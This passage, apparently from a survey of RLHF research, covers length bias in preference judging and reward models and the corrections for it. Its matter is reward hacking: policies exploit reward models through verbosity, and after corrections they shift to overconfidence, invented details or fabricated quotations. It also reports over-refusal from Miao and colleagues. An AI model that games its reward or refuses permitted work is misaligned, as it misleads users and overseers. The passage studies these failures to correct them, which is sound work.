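The operators of Chatbot Arena made a similar correction to people's votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) starts from the Bradley-Terry model that already produced the site's scores and adds terms for style:

P(voters prefer A) = σ( β_A − β_B + sum of c × z over the style features ).

Here β is a model's score, c is the weight of a feature, and z is the relative difference between the two responses on that feature. The four features are length in tokens and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. z is a rescaled version of (A − B)/(A + B), where A and B are the two responses' values for the feature. Responses of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02 before rescaling, while responses of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33.

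Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit of z is a standard deviation, as is usual, a response one unit longer would win about 56 per cent of the votes against an otherwise equal one. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the weight for lists rose to 0.111. Much of the apparent preference for lists was therefore probably a preference for the longer responses that contain them.

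After controlling for both length and formatting, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th in the overall ranking and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Formatting affected Claude 3 Opus's rank more than length did. Controlling for formatting alone moved it to 8th, while controlling for length alone moved it only to 14th.

Formatting may matter even more when the grader is a language model. Soumik had the five judges and two people compare plain prose with the same content presented using headers, lists and bold text. On 30 pairs, the people chose the formatted version 57 per cent of the time, GPT-4o chose it 53 per cent of the time, and the other four judges chose it 73 to 97 per cent of the time. A leaderboard that uses such judges and corrects only for length would still reward heavy formatting.

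Adjustments of this kind are now common. Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena added two more terms to the regression in May 2026 to correct for biases in a new source of votes. They account for the advantages a response gets from appearing on the left and from coming from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that controls for response length, formatting and loading time.

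### The objection that length carries information

Like Stiennon and colleagues' adjustment, these corrections may remove credit for useful content as well as for padding. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) make this case in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*. They divide a response's quality into desirability, which covers things like correctness and consistency, and information mass, the amount of information it contains. They argue that length affects a judge's verdict mainly by increasing information mass.

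Some of the evidence comes from changing the prompt given to GPT-4 and comparing the results with its usual responses. Repeating a response three times tripled its length without adding information, and the judge preferred the original. Responses full of broad, unrelated detail also lost, so this judge, at least, did not reward length alone. Asking for a comprehensive response raised the win rate, and asking for a brief one lowered it.

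Hu and colleagues also had people compare the responses with AlpacaEval's baseline. The table shows the win rates according to people, the judge, and the judge after length control.

| GPT-4 prompted for | People | Judge | Judge, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A concise response | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| A detailed response | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| A detailed, relevant and logical response | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

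The judge's ordinary win rate was within about five points of the human win rate in every row. The length-controlled rate differed from the human rate by 16 points on average, and it placed the responses people liked best slightly below the baseline.

There is a good reply to this, at least when the aim is to rank models. Dubois and colleagues wanted a score that wouldn't change much when the prompt changed, because people read a leaderboard to learn about the model, not its instructions. GPT-4 wrote all the responses in the table, so its score should be similar in all three rows. They also state that their method assumes the reader wants to compare models as if their responses were equally long.

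Correcting for length is less reliable when a model's brevity is itself a fault. Dubois and colleagues demonstrated this by trying to cheat their own method. They cut GPT-4's responses to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The ordinary win rate was 3.7 per cent. But because the short responses lost and the full-length ones won, the regression attributed the losses to length and predicted a win rate of 25.9 per cent at equal length. In effect, the model got credit for text that it hadn't shown the user. Dubois and colleagues then added a penalty on large values of the length coefficient, φ, which makes the regression attribute losses to the model first. That lowered the score to 12.2 per cent, still more than three times the ordinary win rate.

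Hu and colleagues still want to control for length, but their alternative, AdapAlpaca, does so before the judging. GPT-4 wrote five reference answers to each instruction, one for each length band from 0–200 to 800–1,000 words, and the judge compares each response with the reference in the same band. With this method, the judge's win rates were within about one point of the human win rates for all three prompts.

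But matching responses by length also takes away credit for useful detail. People preferred the detailed responses to the usual baseline 61.6 per cent of the time, but to references of similar length only 56.0 per cent of the time. Some of that drop may be fair, if the extra length was padding, but some may be lost credit for details the reader needed. The matching is also rough, because a 30-word response and a 190-word one fall in the same band.

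Neither method can tell these cases apart, and information mass can't either. Hu and colleagues measure it with entropy, which reflects how much information a text contains, whether or not the reader needs it. Adding argon to the incomplete answer about gases would increase information mass, and so would adding the remark about gravity.

LMSYS acknowledges that its correction relies on observational voting data, so something else could raise both length and quality, such as a worked explanation in the answer to a reasoning question. It hopes to run randomised trials, which could show how much voters value length for its own sake. Graders would still have to check a response's content against the request to decide whether it is too long.

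## Removing length from the reward, and what can take its place

Leaderboard operators can correct for length after people have voted. In training, the correction comes first, and the policy then learns to write whatever the corrected reward favours, even where the correction is wrong. Developers have tried to remove length from the reward by changing the preference data, the reward model, its scores and how the policy learns from them. Most of these corrections shorten responses, but it is harder to show that they improve them, because a policy that can no longer gain reward through length may find something else that the reward model overvalues.

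### Balancing the data

If longer responses win more often than shorter ones in the preference data, developers can sample the pairs so that the two win about equally often. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, did this for a set of small reward models, which they needed for deciding which preference pairs were worth training on. Let f be the share of pairs in which the preferred response is at least as long as the rejected one. They draw a training set in which that share becomes

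f′ = e^(f/τ) / ( e^(f/τ) + e^((1−f)/τ) ).

The setting τ controls how far the balancing goes. When f is 60 per cent and τ is 1, the new share is 55 per cent, and larger values of τ bring it closer to half. A very small τ increases the imbalance instead, and at 0.1 the share rises to 88 per cent.

Balancing the data removes the overall length imbalance, but a reward model can still learn to rely on length from the remaining data, as Singhal and colleagues found with the RLCD dataset.

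### Charging for each token

A more direct method is to subtract a fixed amount for every token the policy writes:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ × n(y) / 100.

Here n(y) is the number of tokens in the response and λ is the penalty per 100 tokens. If λ is 4, a 300-token response has to score four points more than a 200-token response before the penalty to end up with the same reward. Whether four points is a lot depends on the reward model, since its scores have no natural unit.

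The charge is the same whatever the tokens contain. A patient's dose plan for eight weeks costs far more than a rambling answer about atmospheric gases, although the plan has no wasted lines. (Rewarding the necessary content directly is a different approach, with its own difficulties.)

Zhang and colleagues put a similar term into the training of the reward model itself. Their loss for each pair is

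−log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) − ρ × [length of chosen − length of rejected] ),

and when they later use the reward model to compare two responses, they subtract ρ times the difference in length again. On paper, these two steps cancel out. If we write s for r − ρ × length, the loss is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss for s, and s is also the score they end up using. A reward model that could learn any function would therefore give the same final scores with the term as without it.

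Real reward models are less flexible, and the term seems to have had some effect. Zhang and colleagues report worse results when they set ρ to zero or made it very large. Leaving out both the term and the balanced sampling also weakened the policies they trained on the selected data.

### Giving length its own output

The cancellation suggests a better design, in which one part of the reward model learns the effect of length and the developers then throw that part away. Lichang Chen and colleagues (2024) built a reward model of this kind, called ODIN. It has two outputs, q for quality and l for length, and training fits their sum to the human choices:

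P(a person prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ( [q(x, y₁) + l(x, y₁)] − [q(x, y₂) + l(x, y₂)] ).

The policy is trained with only q as the reward. The choices alone don't determine how a score is split between q and l, because adding an amount to q and subtracting it from l leaves the sum unchanged. Chen and colleagues therefore add loss terms that push the correlation between q and length towards zero and raise the correlation between l and length.

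Those terms act on the correlation between reward and length regardless of its cause, so they can remove credit for completeness as well as for padding, as the length-controlled win rate can.

Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CoLD*, use a related design for reward models that grade the individual steps of a mathematical solution. A second network, the bias estimator, learns the part of the score that goes with length. With r for the reward model's score, b for the estimator's output, and c and α for two fixed settings, the corrected score of a step is

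r* = (r − c) × σ(b) − α × length.

During training, one extra term penalises correlation between r and length, and another encourages correlation between b and length. Zheng and colleagues had Llama-3-70B-Instruct write 16 solutions to each problem and used the corrected scores to pick one. The chosen solutions averaged 61.5 per cent accuracy on two benchmarks, compared with 57.9 per cent for those picked using the uncorrected scores, and were about two fifths shorter. Mathematics is a favourable case, though, because a correct solution can often be shortened a lot and still be correct.

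### Subtracting the reward that length predicts

Developers can also correct a finished reward model without retraining it. Zeyu Huang and colleagues (2025) propose collecting its scores for many responses, estimating the average score at each length, and subtracting that average:

r*(x, y) = r(x, y) − γ × m(length of y).

The function m is a smooth curve fit to the scores by locally weighted regression, so its value at 200 tokens depends mostly on responses of about 200 tokens. Setting γ to 1 subtracts all of the predicted reward.

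Suppose responses of 100 tokens score 2 on average and responses of 300 tokens score 4. Subtracting the average for each length leaves 0.5 for a 300-token response that scored 4.5 and 1 for a 100-token response that scored 3, so the shorter response now ranks higher. This is an improvement if the longer response scored higher because of padding, but a mistake if it scored higher because of content that the shorter one left out. The curve of average score against length can't distinguish the two cases.

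When Zheng and colleagues tried this calibration on scores for mathematical steps, accuracy fell by 3.6 to 7.7 percentage points for all three models that wrote the solutions. Huang and colleagues had designed it for scores of whole responses, so this isn't a test of its intended use, but it shows that subtracting the effect of length can reduce accuracy.

### Rescaling rewards within a group

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, leave the reward model alone and change how the policy learns from it. They start from group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm. The policy writes several responses to the same prompt, and each response gets an advantage:

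A = (R − average R in the group) / (standard deviation of R in the group).

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

A fixed length penalty causes trouble here. If S is a score that falls as a response gets longer, and the reward becomes R + λS, the top line of the advantage becomes

(R − average R) + λ(S − average S).

When the responses in a group are about equally good, the first part is close to zero, so length alone determines which ones the policy learns from. The policy can then raise its reward by writing less and less without getting better at the task. In Li and colleagues' tests, length fell quickly and task performance suffered at every penalty strength they tried.

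In mathematics, developers often avoid the problem by applying the length penalty only to correct solutions. Chat responses can't be divided as clearly into correct and incorrect. Li and colleagues instead penalized only responses whose reward was above a threshold, but every threshold they tried led to a lower reward than ordinary GRPO and to responses shorter than the original model's.

Their own method, Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR3), divides the reward instead of subtracting from it:

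R′ = R / ( 1 + α × ℓ / ℓ̄ ).

Here ℓ is the length of the response, ℓ̄ is the average length in its group, and α sets the strength. The following table shows the effect when ℓ̄ is 200 tokens and α is 0.33.

| Original reward | Rescaled, 100 tokens | Rescaled, 300 tokens | Cost of the extra 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

Extra length lowers the reward substantially for a good response but barely changes it for a bad one, so the policy gains little by shortening a bad response. Each response is compared only with others to the same prompt, so a dose plan isn't penalised for being longer than an answer about gases. The method still depends on the reward model to detect when a short response has left something out.

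The original reward must not be negative, because dividing a negative number by a larger one brings it closer to zero, which would reward length. Li and colleagues therefore compare each response with a reference response and pass the difference in scores through σ, which gives a number between 0 and 1. They choose the largest α for which, at the start of training, a response with the highest reward in its group and average length almost always has an advantage of at least zero.

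The rule gave 0.33 for mathematics but 0.00133 for chat. At the lower value, a response twice the average length loses about 0.13 per cent more of its reward than one of average length. This small difference can still matter when the rewards in a group are nearly equal, because dividing by their standard deviation magnifies it.

Li and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3 on chat prompts and tested them on Arena-Hard-Auto and AlpacaEval, which both use language-model judges. The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled win rates, but the Arena-Hard-Auto scores here are not corrected for length.

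| Model and training | Arena-Hard-Auto score | Average tokens | AlpacaEval win rate | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| Qwen3-8B, GR3 | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
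| Qwen3-4B, GR3 | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |

Ordinary training doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's responses on Arena-Hard-Auto. GR3 kept the length almost unchanged and still scored slightly higher. A judge's preference for length would have helped the longer responses, so it can't explain GR3's higher score. For Qwen3-4B, ordinary training lowered the length-controlled win rate from 40.1 to 33.9 per cent, while GR3 raised it.

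These are good results, but they cover only the judges' preferences and the length of the responses. Li and colleagues don't report whether the trained chat models became less factually accurate or expressed more confidence in their answers.

### Watching for length during training

Those chat experiments used the Skywork reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B. It had shown only a weak preference for length in Fein and colleagues' same-prompt tests, yet ordinary training with it doubled the length of the responses.

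MiniMax (2025), a Chinese AI company, describes a similar experience in its report on the reasoning model MiniMax-M1. Its reward models, which were themselves language models, favored longer outputs over better and more concise ones. The company first tried to fix this before training the policy, by giving the reward models data with a wider range of lengths and quality, adding examples designed to expose the weakness, and changing the models' design. But these measures and the accompanying offline tests often failed to prevent length bias once policy training began.

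MiniMax therefore began to monitor length during training. If outputs grew longer without a matching gain in task success or depth of reasoning, the team immediately recalibrated the reward model. It also limited the effect of extreme rewards. The report gives no figures for how often this happened or how much it helped, and it concerns long reasoning outputs, where extra length can be useful. It is still a valuable account from a developer training a large model, and it raises the question of why the offline tests missed the problem.

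### How a correction can pass its test and fail in training

Lamparth and colleagues answer that question with a mathematical argument about a failure they call reward bias substitution, in which a correction removes one unwanted feature from the reward and the policy starts to exploit another.

Consider a correction that estimates how much a reward model's score depends on length and subtracts that amount:

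r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − g × length of y.

The developer calculates g by regression on a fixed set of responses, so the corrected score has no linear dependence on length in that set. Regression guarantees this result, so confirming it on the same responses doesn't show what a policy will do.

The policy doesn't stay with those responses. With the usual penalty for departing from the original model, the best possible policy is

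π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp( r′(x, y) / β ).

Training starts from the original model's probabilities and shifts them towards responses with a high corrected reward. The result depends on the original model's tendencies as well as on the reward.

In a small example based on Lamparth and colleagues' formulas, the reward is the sum of two features, length and confidence of tone, and readers want neither for its own sake. In the original model's responses, both features are normally distributed with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is ρ. If β is 1, training raises the average of each feature by 1 + ρ. If the developer first removes length from the reward, training raises average confidence by 1 and still changes average length by ρ.

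| Correlation in the original model's responses | Rise in confidence, length rewarded | Rise in confidence, length removed |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| +0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

In the first row, the original model's longer responses tend to be less confident, perhaps because they contain more qualifications. Rewarding length lowered confidence, and removing that reward raises it. In the last row, the same correction reduces confidence. A test on a fixed set of responses gives the same result for all three rows, because the reward model is also the same in each.

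Lamparth and colleagues prove a more general version. They construct four original models that get identical scores on any metric calculated from a fixed test set, even one that uses the true quality of each response. After the same correction, training succeeds for one model and has a different outcome for each of the other three. The outcomes differ in whether the quality of the trained policy's responses went up and whether another unwanted feature changed.

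| Quality after the correction | No other unwanted feature changed | Another unwanted feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Unchanged | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Lower | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

A correction can also change the scale of the scores. Halving every score leaves the ranking of responses unchanged, so accuracy on a benchmark of paired responses stays the same. But a policy trained on the halved scores stays closer to the original model, as if β had doubled.

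The proof shows that a fixed test can fail, not that it usually does. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Xueru Wen and colleagues, who trained ten reward models of varying quality and optimised a policy against each. The reward models' accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation with the results of 0.75 when the reward model picked the best of several responses, and 0.61 when it trained the policy. A fixed test is therefore a useful first filter, but a poor substitute for examining the trained policy.

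### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues tested whether substitution happens in practice by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, with GRPO. The reward was the score from the same Skywork model that Li and colleagues used, minus a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. They ran each setting with four random seeds, for twelve runs of 600 steps each.

They then measured response length on new chat prompts and tested the models on two sets of 1,000 questions, one from MMLU and one from TriviaQA. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. TriviaQA asks general-knowledge questions that the model must answer in its own words, and for these the model also had to state how likely its answer was to be right.

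| Measure | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Right answers abandoned when the user objects | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

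The penalty shortened responses, as intended. But with the penalty set at 8 points, the model's TriviaQA accuracy was 15 percentage points lower than without it, while its stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Its confidence also became a worse guide to whether an answer was right. The chance that a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one (AUROC) fell from 0.72 to 0.65. Training without the penalty caused none of this, so the penalty must be responsible.

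The correction would have looked successful to anyone who checked only length and MMLU. TriviaQA answers are usually a few words long, so it seems unlikely that the model ran out of room to answer. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the policy replaced length with confidence. As they point out, other researchers have found that reward models give higher scores to confident answers and lower scores to correct answers that contain qualifications, and a length penalty adds to the incentive to drop the qualifications.

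The evidence of harm is stronger than the evidence for this explanation. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the growing mismatch came from the drop in accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues didn't test whether the policy was earning its reward through confidence. They also didn't count refusals, which would have lowered accuracy too, though they think refusals are an unlikely cause. If confidence was only a by-product, the result would fit overcorrection better than substitution. Results also varied considerably between runs, with a 95 per cent interval of 29 to 52 per cent for TriviaQA accuracy at the highest penalty.

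The size of the penalty matters as well. Training without a penalty lengthened responses only from 192 to 204 tokens, perhaps because the team cut off every training response at 256 tokens, so there was little verbosity to correct. A penalty of 4 brought the average back to about its starting length, and its effect on accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance with four seeds. The clear damage came at a penalty of 8, which made responses shorter than they had been before training. A developer who only wants to undo the lengthening might therefore see less harm than the headline result suggests.

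The experiment used one policy with three billion parameters, one reward model and one set of training prompts. Much larger models may respond differently. Lamparth and colleagues cite some supporting evidence from Miao and colleagues, who trained three other small models with a length penalty and a different reward model. Their win rates still declined late in training, and the remaining problem was that the models were too cautious and refused too often. Miao and colleagues showed this overcaution with examples but didn't compare refusals with and without the penalty.

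A policy can also exploit a reward model's preferences for things other than length. Zifan Wang and colleagues audited the Skywork model from this experiment by rewriting responses without changing their length. Of the 17 features they tested, the reward model favoured ten that a strong language-model judge disfavoured. These included triple spaces between words, invented supporting details, and a made-up quotation attributed to a named official.

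### Re-testing two published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two corrections on the five reward models from Fein and colleagues' study. One was Huang and colleagues' calibration, with γ at 1. The other was Fein and colleagues' own method, which removes length from the numbers inside the reward model. Before a reward model produces its score, it represents the response as a long list of numbers, h. Fein and colleagues take the average h of long responses and subtract the average h of short responses to the same prompts. Scaled to length 1, the difference is a direction, v, and they remove it from every response:

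h′ = h − (h · v) v.

For this test, a small Llama model wrote 64 responses to each prompt and the reward model picked the highest-scoring one. This is simpler than training a policy, but it shows which responses the corrected reward scores highest. The test used 512 prompts from AlpacaEval and 807 mathematics problems from GSM8K.

Across all the AlpacaEval responses together, the calibration almost eliminated the correlation between length and reward, reducing its average size from 0.316 to 0.037. But the reward model is only used to choose between responses to the same prompt, and the calibration's effect was different within each prompt. The win rates in the table are length-controlled and compare responses picked with the corrected reward against those picked with the original one.

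| Reward model | Same-prompt correlation, original | After calibration | After removing direction | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, removing direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
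| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

After calibration, all four newer reward models favoured the shorter of two responses to the same prompt, and three of them depended more strongly on length than before. This can happen because different prompts call for different lengths. Suppose responses to one prompt average 50 tokens and 1 point, responses to another average 250 tokens and 3 points, and length makes no difference among responses to either prompt. The curve through all the scores rises by one point per 100 tokens. Subtracting this curve from the scores introduces a penalty of one point per 100 tokens among responses to the same prompt.

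On the mathematics problems, the calibration instead left all four newer models favouring longer solutions, more strongly than they had favoured either longer or shorter ones before. One possible reason is that harder problems have longer solutions and lower scores, so the curve slopes down and subtracting it rewards length. Accuracy fell from 71.5 to 67.9 per cent with the AllenAI model and changed by less than one percentage point with the others.

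Removing the direction worked better overall. It brought the same-prompt correlation on AlpacaEval closer to zero for all five reward models and raised the win rate for four. This may be because Fein and colleagues estimate their direction from responses to the same prompt. For the AllenAI model, however, removing the direction produced the worst win rate in the table. That model already tended to score shorter responses slightly higher, so it had no bias towards length to remove.

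Three of the five people who ran this comparison also helped develop the method that came out ahead. They used only one calibration setting, although the calibration's developers report that a γ of about 1.4 worked best on RewardBench. The changes in win rate from calibration are small, all within two points of an even split. The finding about same-prompt correlations is more convincing because it concerns which responses a reward model picks and doesn't depend on a judge. The cases where quality fell could be either overcorrection or substitution, since nobody measured confidence or any other feature of the chosen responses.

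### What thirty published corrections leave open

Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training, many of them about length. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, although the evidence for two of these comes from the re-test. Another twelve reported an improvement in the responses that a policy produced or a reward model selected, but didn't check them for a stated list of other unwanted features. The remaining thirteen didn't measure the effect on the quality of a policy's responses. None of the 30 measured whether responses became more confident.

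Many of the corrections may have worked, but the published evidence doesn't show whether they also had side effects. Li and colleagues, for example, tested the policies trained with GR3, and their results rule out the simplest failure, in which responses get shorter and judges rate them worse. But judges may like a confident tone as much as reward models do, so a high score from a judge doesn't rule out the change that Lamparth and colleagues saw on TriviaQA.

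### Testing the trained policy

Lamparth and colleagues propose examining what the policy writes after the correction and tracking several features at once. They prove that this is enough to tell the outcomes apart if the tester can measure response quality and has listed the unwanted features that matter. A developer can start with a short training run, or have the corrected reward model pick the best of many responses, as in the re-test, so a full run isn't always necessary.

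They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, which is a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They include sycophancy partly because it can vary with length. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight models to people who had asked a Reddit forum whether they were in the wrong and been told they were. Responses that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after allowing for differences between models and prompts. A reward that favours short responses could therefore also favour agreement. In the training experiment, though, the penalty had no clear effect on how often the model gave up a right answer when the user objected.

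Developers should also try the correction on at least two original models from different families, since the proof shows that the same reward can have different effects on different models. Lamparth and colleagues' training run used only one. They advise reporting how widely the reward model's scores spread before and after the correction, which would reveal a change of scale. They also advise measuring quality with a judge that doesn't share the reward model's criteria.

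If quality falls, the developer can repeat the test with only part of the correction:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − c × g × length of y, with c between 0 and 1.

If some value of c gives better results than no correction, the full correction was too strong. Otherwise, the longer responses probably contained information that readers needed, and a weaker penalty won't recover it.

MiniMax follows part of this advice by monitoring the policy during training and comparing length with task success. This might miss a policy that became overconfident while its length stayed steady. Tracking more features would catch more changes, but a policy can always change in a way nobody thought to measure. Lamparth and colleagues therefore suggest that developers limit their claims to the features they tracked.

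## Training with separate rewards for irrelevance, factual error and omission

A length penalty cannot distinguish padding from useful detail. In 2023, Wu and colleagues addressed the problem more directly by training one reward model to detect irrelevant or repeated text, another to detect factual errors and a third to score completeness. They then trained a policy on the weighted sum of the three rewards. They called this method Fine-Grained RLHF, after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a policy on rewards learned from human judgments.

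### What the annotators marked

The policy was T5-large, a model with fewer than a billion parameters, and it had to answer factual questions from a few Wikipedia passages. Many questions were ambiguous, such as who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, when two people held the office. The model was first trained on 1,000 human-written answers. Annotators then marked the faults in its answers to about 3,350 other questions.

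| Type of error | What annotators marked | Unit of text | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance, repetition or incoherence | The words at fault | Part of a sentence | +1 without an error, −1 with one |
| Factual error | Words that the passages contradict or don't support | Sentence | +1 without an error, −1 with one |
| Omission | Passage sentences with the missing information | Whole answer | A score with no fixed range |

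The units were chosen based on how well annotators agreed. Two annotators rarely marked exactly the same words, but they agreed 83 per cent of the time on whether a part of a sentence had an error of the first type. Guessing would give about 50 per cent, since roughly half the parts in the training data had one. They agreed on factual errors in 92 per cent of sentences, and on whether an answer was complete in 85 per cent of cases.

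Irrelevance took priority over factual error, so annotators didn't check whether an irrelevant phrase was true. The first error type, which included irrelevance and incoherence, made up 76 per cent of everything they highlighted, though very few of those errors were incoherence. They also found 75 per cent of the answers incomplete.

The relevance model takes only the question and the answer as input, while the factual model also takes the passages. The completeness model was trained on pairs of answers with the Bradley-Terry loss. In each pair, the better answer was the one that covered more of the passage material used in the annotators' corrected version.

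### How the rewards add up

Apart from the usual penalty for departing from the original model, the total reward for an answer is

The total reward is a weighted sum of three scores, each with its own weight. The score for irrelevance is the number of parts of the response without an irrelevance error minus the number with one. The score for factual error is the number of sentences without a factual error minus the number with one. The third score measures how complete the response is, so omissions lower it.

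Wu and colleagues mostly used weights of 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness. The policy gets the relevance and factual rewards at the end of the part or sentence they concern, instead of a single score at the end of the response, so it can more easily learn which words caused a penalty.

The question about the three most common gases shows a weakness in this sum. Suppose the relevance and factual models make no mistakes. We can ignore completeness because all four answers below name every gas.

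| Answer | Relevance | Facts | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Nitrogen, oxygen and argon." | 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 1.1 |
| One short sentence for each gas | 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 | 2.4 |
| The same, plus the remark about gravity | 0.3 × (3 − 1) = 0.6 | 0.5 × 4 = 2.0 | 2.6 |
| The same, plus the remark and the recap | 0.3 × (3 − 4) = −0.3 | 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 | 2.2 |

The remark about gravity loses 0.3 for being irrelevant but gains 0.5 for being true. The recap lowers the sum only because its commas divide it into three parts. The shortest answer scores worst because the rewards are summed, not averaged. The factual model may score irrelevant sentences unpredictably, since its training skipped sentences whose only fault was of the first type. But a relevance penalty isn't enough to discourage padding if another reward adds more for the same sentence than the penalty subtracts.

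### What separate rewards changed

Wu and colleagues compared their method with ordinary training on overall preferences, which they collected from the same annotators.

| Policy | Parts without a relevance, repetition or coherence error | Sentences without a factual error | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 51.3% | 74.9% | −0.053 |
| Trained on overall preference | 48.2% | 78.1% | 0.101 |
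| Trained on separate rewards | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 |

Training on overall preference made answers more factual and complete but increased irrelevance, repetition and incoherence. Separate rewards avoided that increase but didn't bring these errors below their starting level. The scores come from the same reward models that trained the policy with separate rewards, which gives that policy an advantage. However, human annotators who checked 200 test answers also found more of these errors after preference training than before it, and fewer with separate rewards.

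Training on separate rewards improved overall quality modestly. Annotators preferred answers from the model trained this way in 30.5 per cent of comparisons, preferred those from the model trained on overall preference in 24.5 per cent, and rated the rest as ties. The difference may be partly because overall quality was hard to predict. The preference model picked the better of two answers only 57.2 per cent of the time, while the completeness model picked the more complete one 70.9 per cent of the time.

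### Changing the relevance weight

Wu and colleagues varied the weight for relevance, leaving the other two unchanged, to see whether the weights could control how much detail the policy gave.

| Relevance weight | Average length | Parts without a relevance, repetition or coherence error | Sentences without a factual error | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 75 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.231 |
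| 0.3 | 99 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 |
| 0.2 | 110 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.241 |

Policies trained with a lower relevance weight wrote longer answers with more irrelevant material, but their answers also scored higher on factual accuracy and completeness. When asked when France joined the American Revolution, all three policies began with the same three sentences, which also mentioned Spanish and Dutch help. The policy with a relevance weight of 0.3 added Britain's declaration of war on France, and the one with a weight of 0.2 also named two treaties.

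Relevance trades off against completeness, as precision does against recall, and less obviously against factual accuracy. Wu and colleagues suggest that a strong relevance reward makes the policy draw less on the passages, so it answers directly and makes more things up.

The scoring method may explain part of the effect. More than 80 per cent of the factual errors that annotators marked were in direct answers, not in background. If one of the two sentences in a direct answer is wrong, adding two correct sentences of background raises the factual score from 50 to 75 per cent without correcting the error. The longer answers may therefore be less of an improvement than their factual scores suggest.

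### Removing one reward at a time

The team also trained policies without one of the three rewards and tested them on a separate set of 500 questions.

| Rewards used | Average length | Parts without a relevance, repetition or coherence error | Sentences without a factual error | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 102 | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.266 |
| No relevance reward | 179 | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.742 |
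| No factual reward | 78 | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.177 |
| No completeness reward | 94 | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.123 |

Without the relevance reward, the policy copied long stretches of the passages. When asked how much it cost to raise the *Costa Concordia*, a cruise ship that ran aground in 2012, it described the accident, the salvage and the tow to the scrapyard, and gave the $2 billion figure twice. It had by far the highest completeness score in the table, but its answers were the least similar to the human-written ones.

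When trained without the factual reward, the policy gave a relevant, one-sentence answer that was wrong. It said that raising the ship cost about $2 billion, but in the passage that figure covers the whole disaster, including compensation and scrapping.

During training with all three rewards, the relevance score rose for about 250 steps and then fell, while the completeness score fell and then rose. Wu and colleagues conclude that the relevance and completeness rewards compete.

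### Background that might help

The relevance model correctly classified 69.6 per cent of the parts it was given. Wu and colleagues read 20 of its mistakes, all of which concerned background information. In some, the model rejected background that annotators had accepted. In others, it accepted background that annotators had marked as irrelevant even though it was closely related to the question.

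Background is hard to classify because its value depends on what the reader already knows and why they are asking. The annotation guidelines avoided this problem by counting background as crucial if a human-written reference answer included it. Anything that was neither an answer nor crucial background counted as irrelevant. But two good writers could choose different background, which would make the same sentence relevant by one reference answer and irrelevant by the other. The relevance model didn't receive the reference answer as input, so it had to predict which background the answer included.

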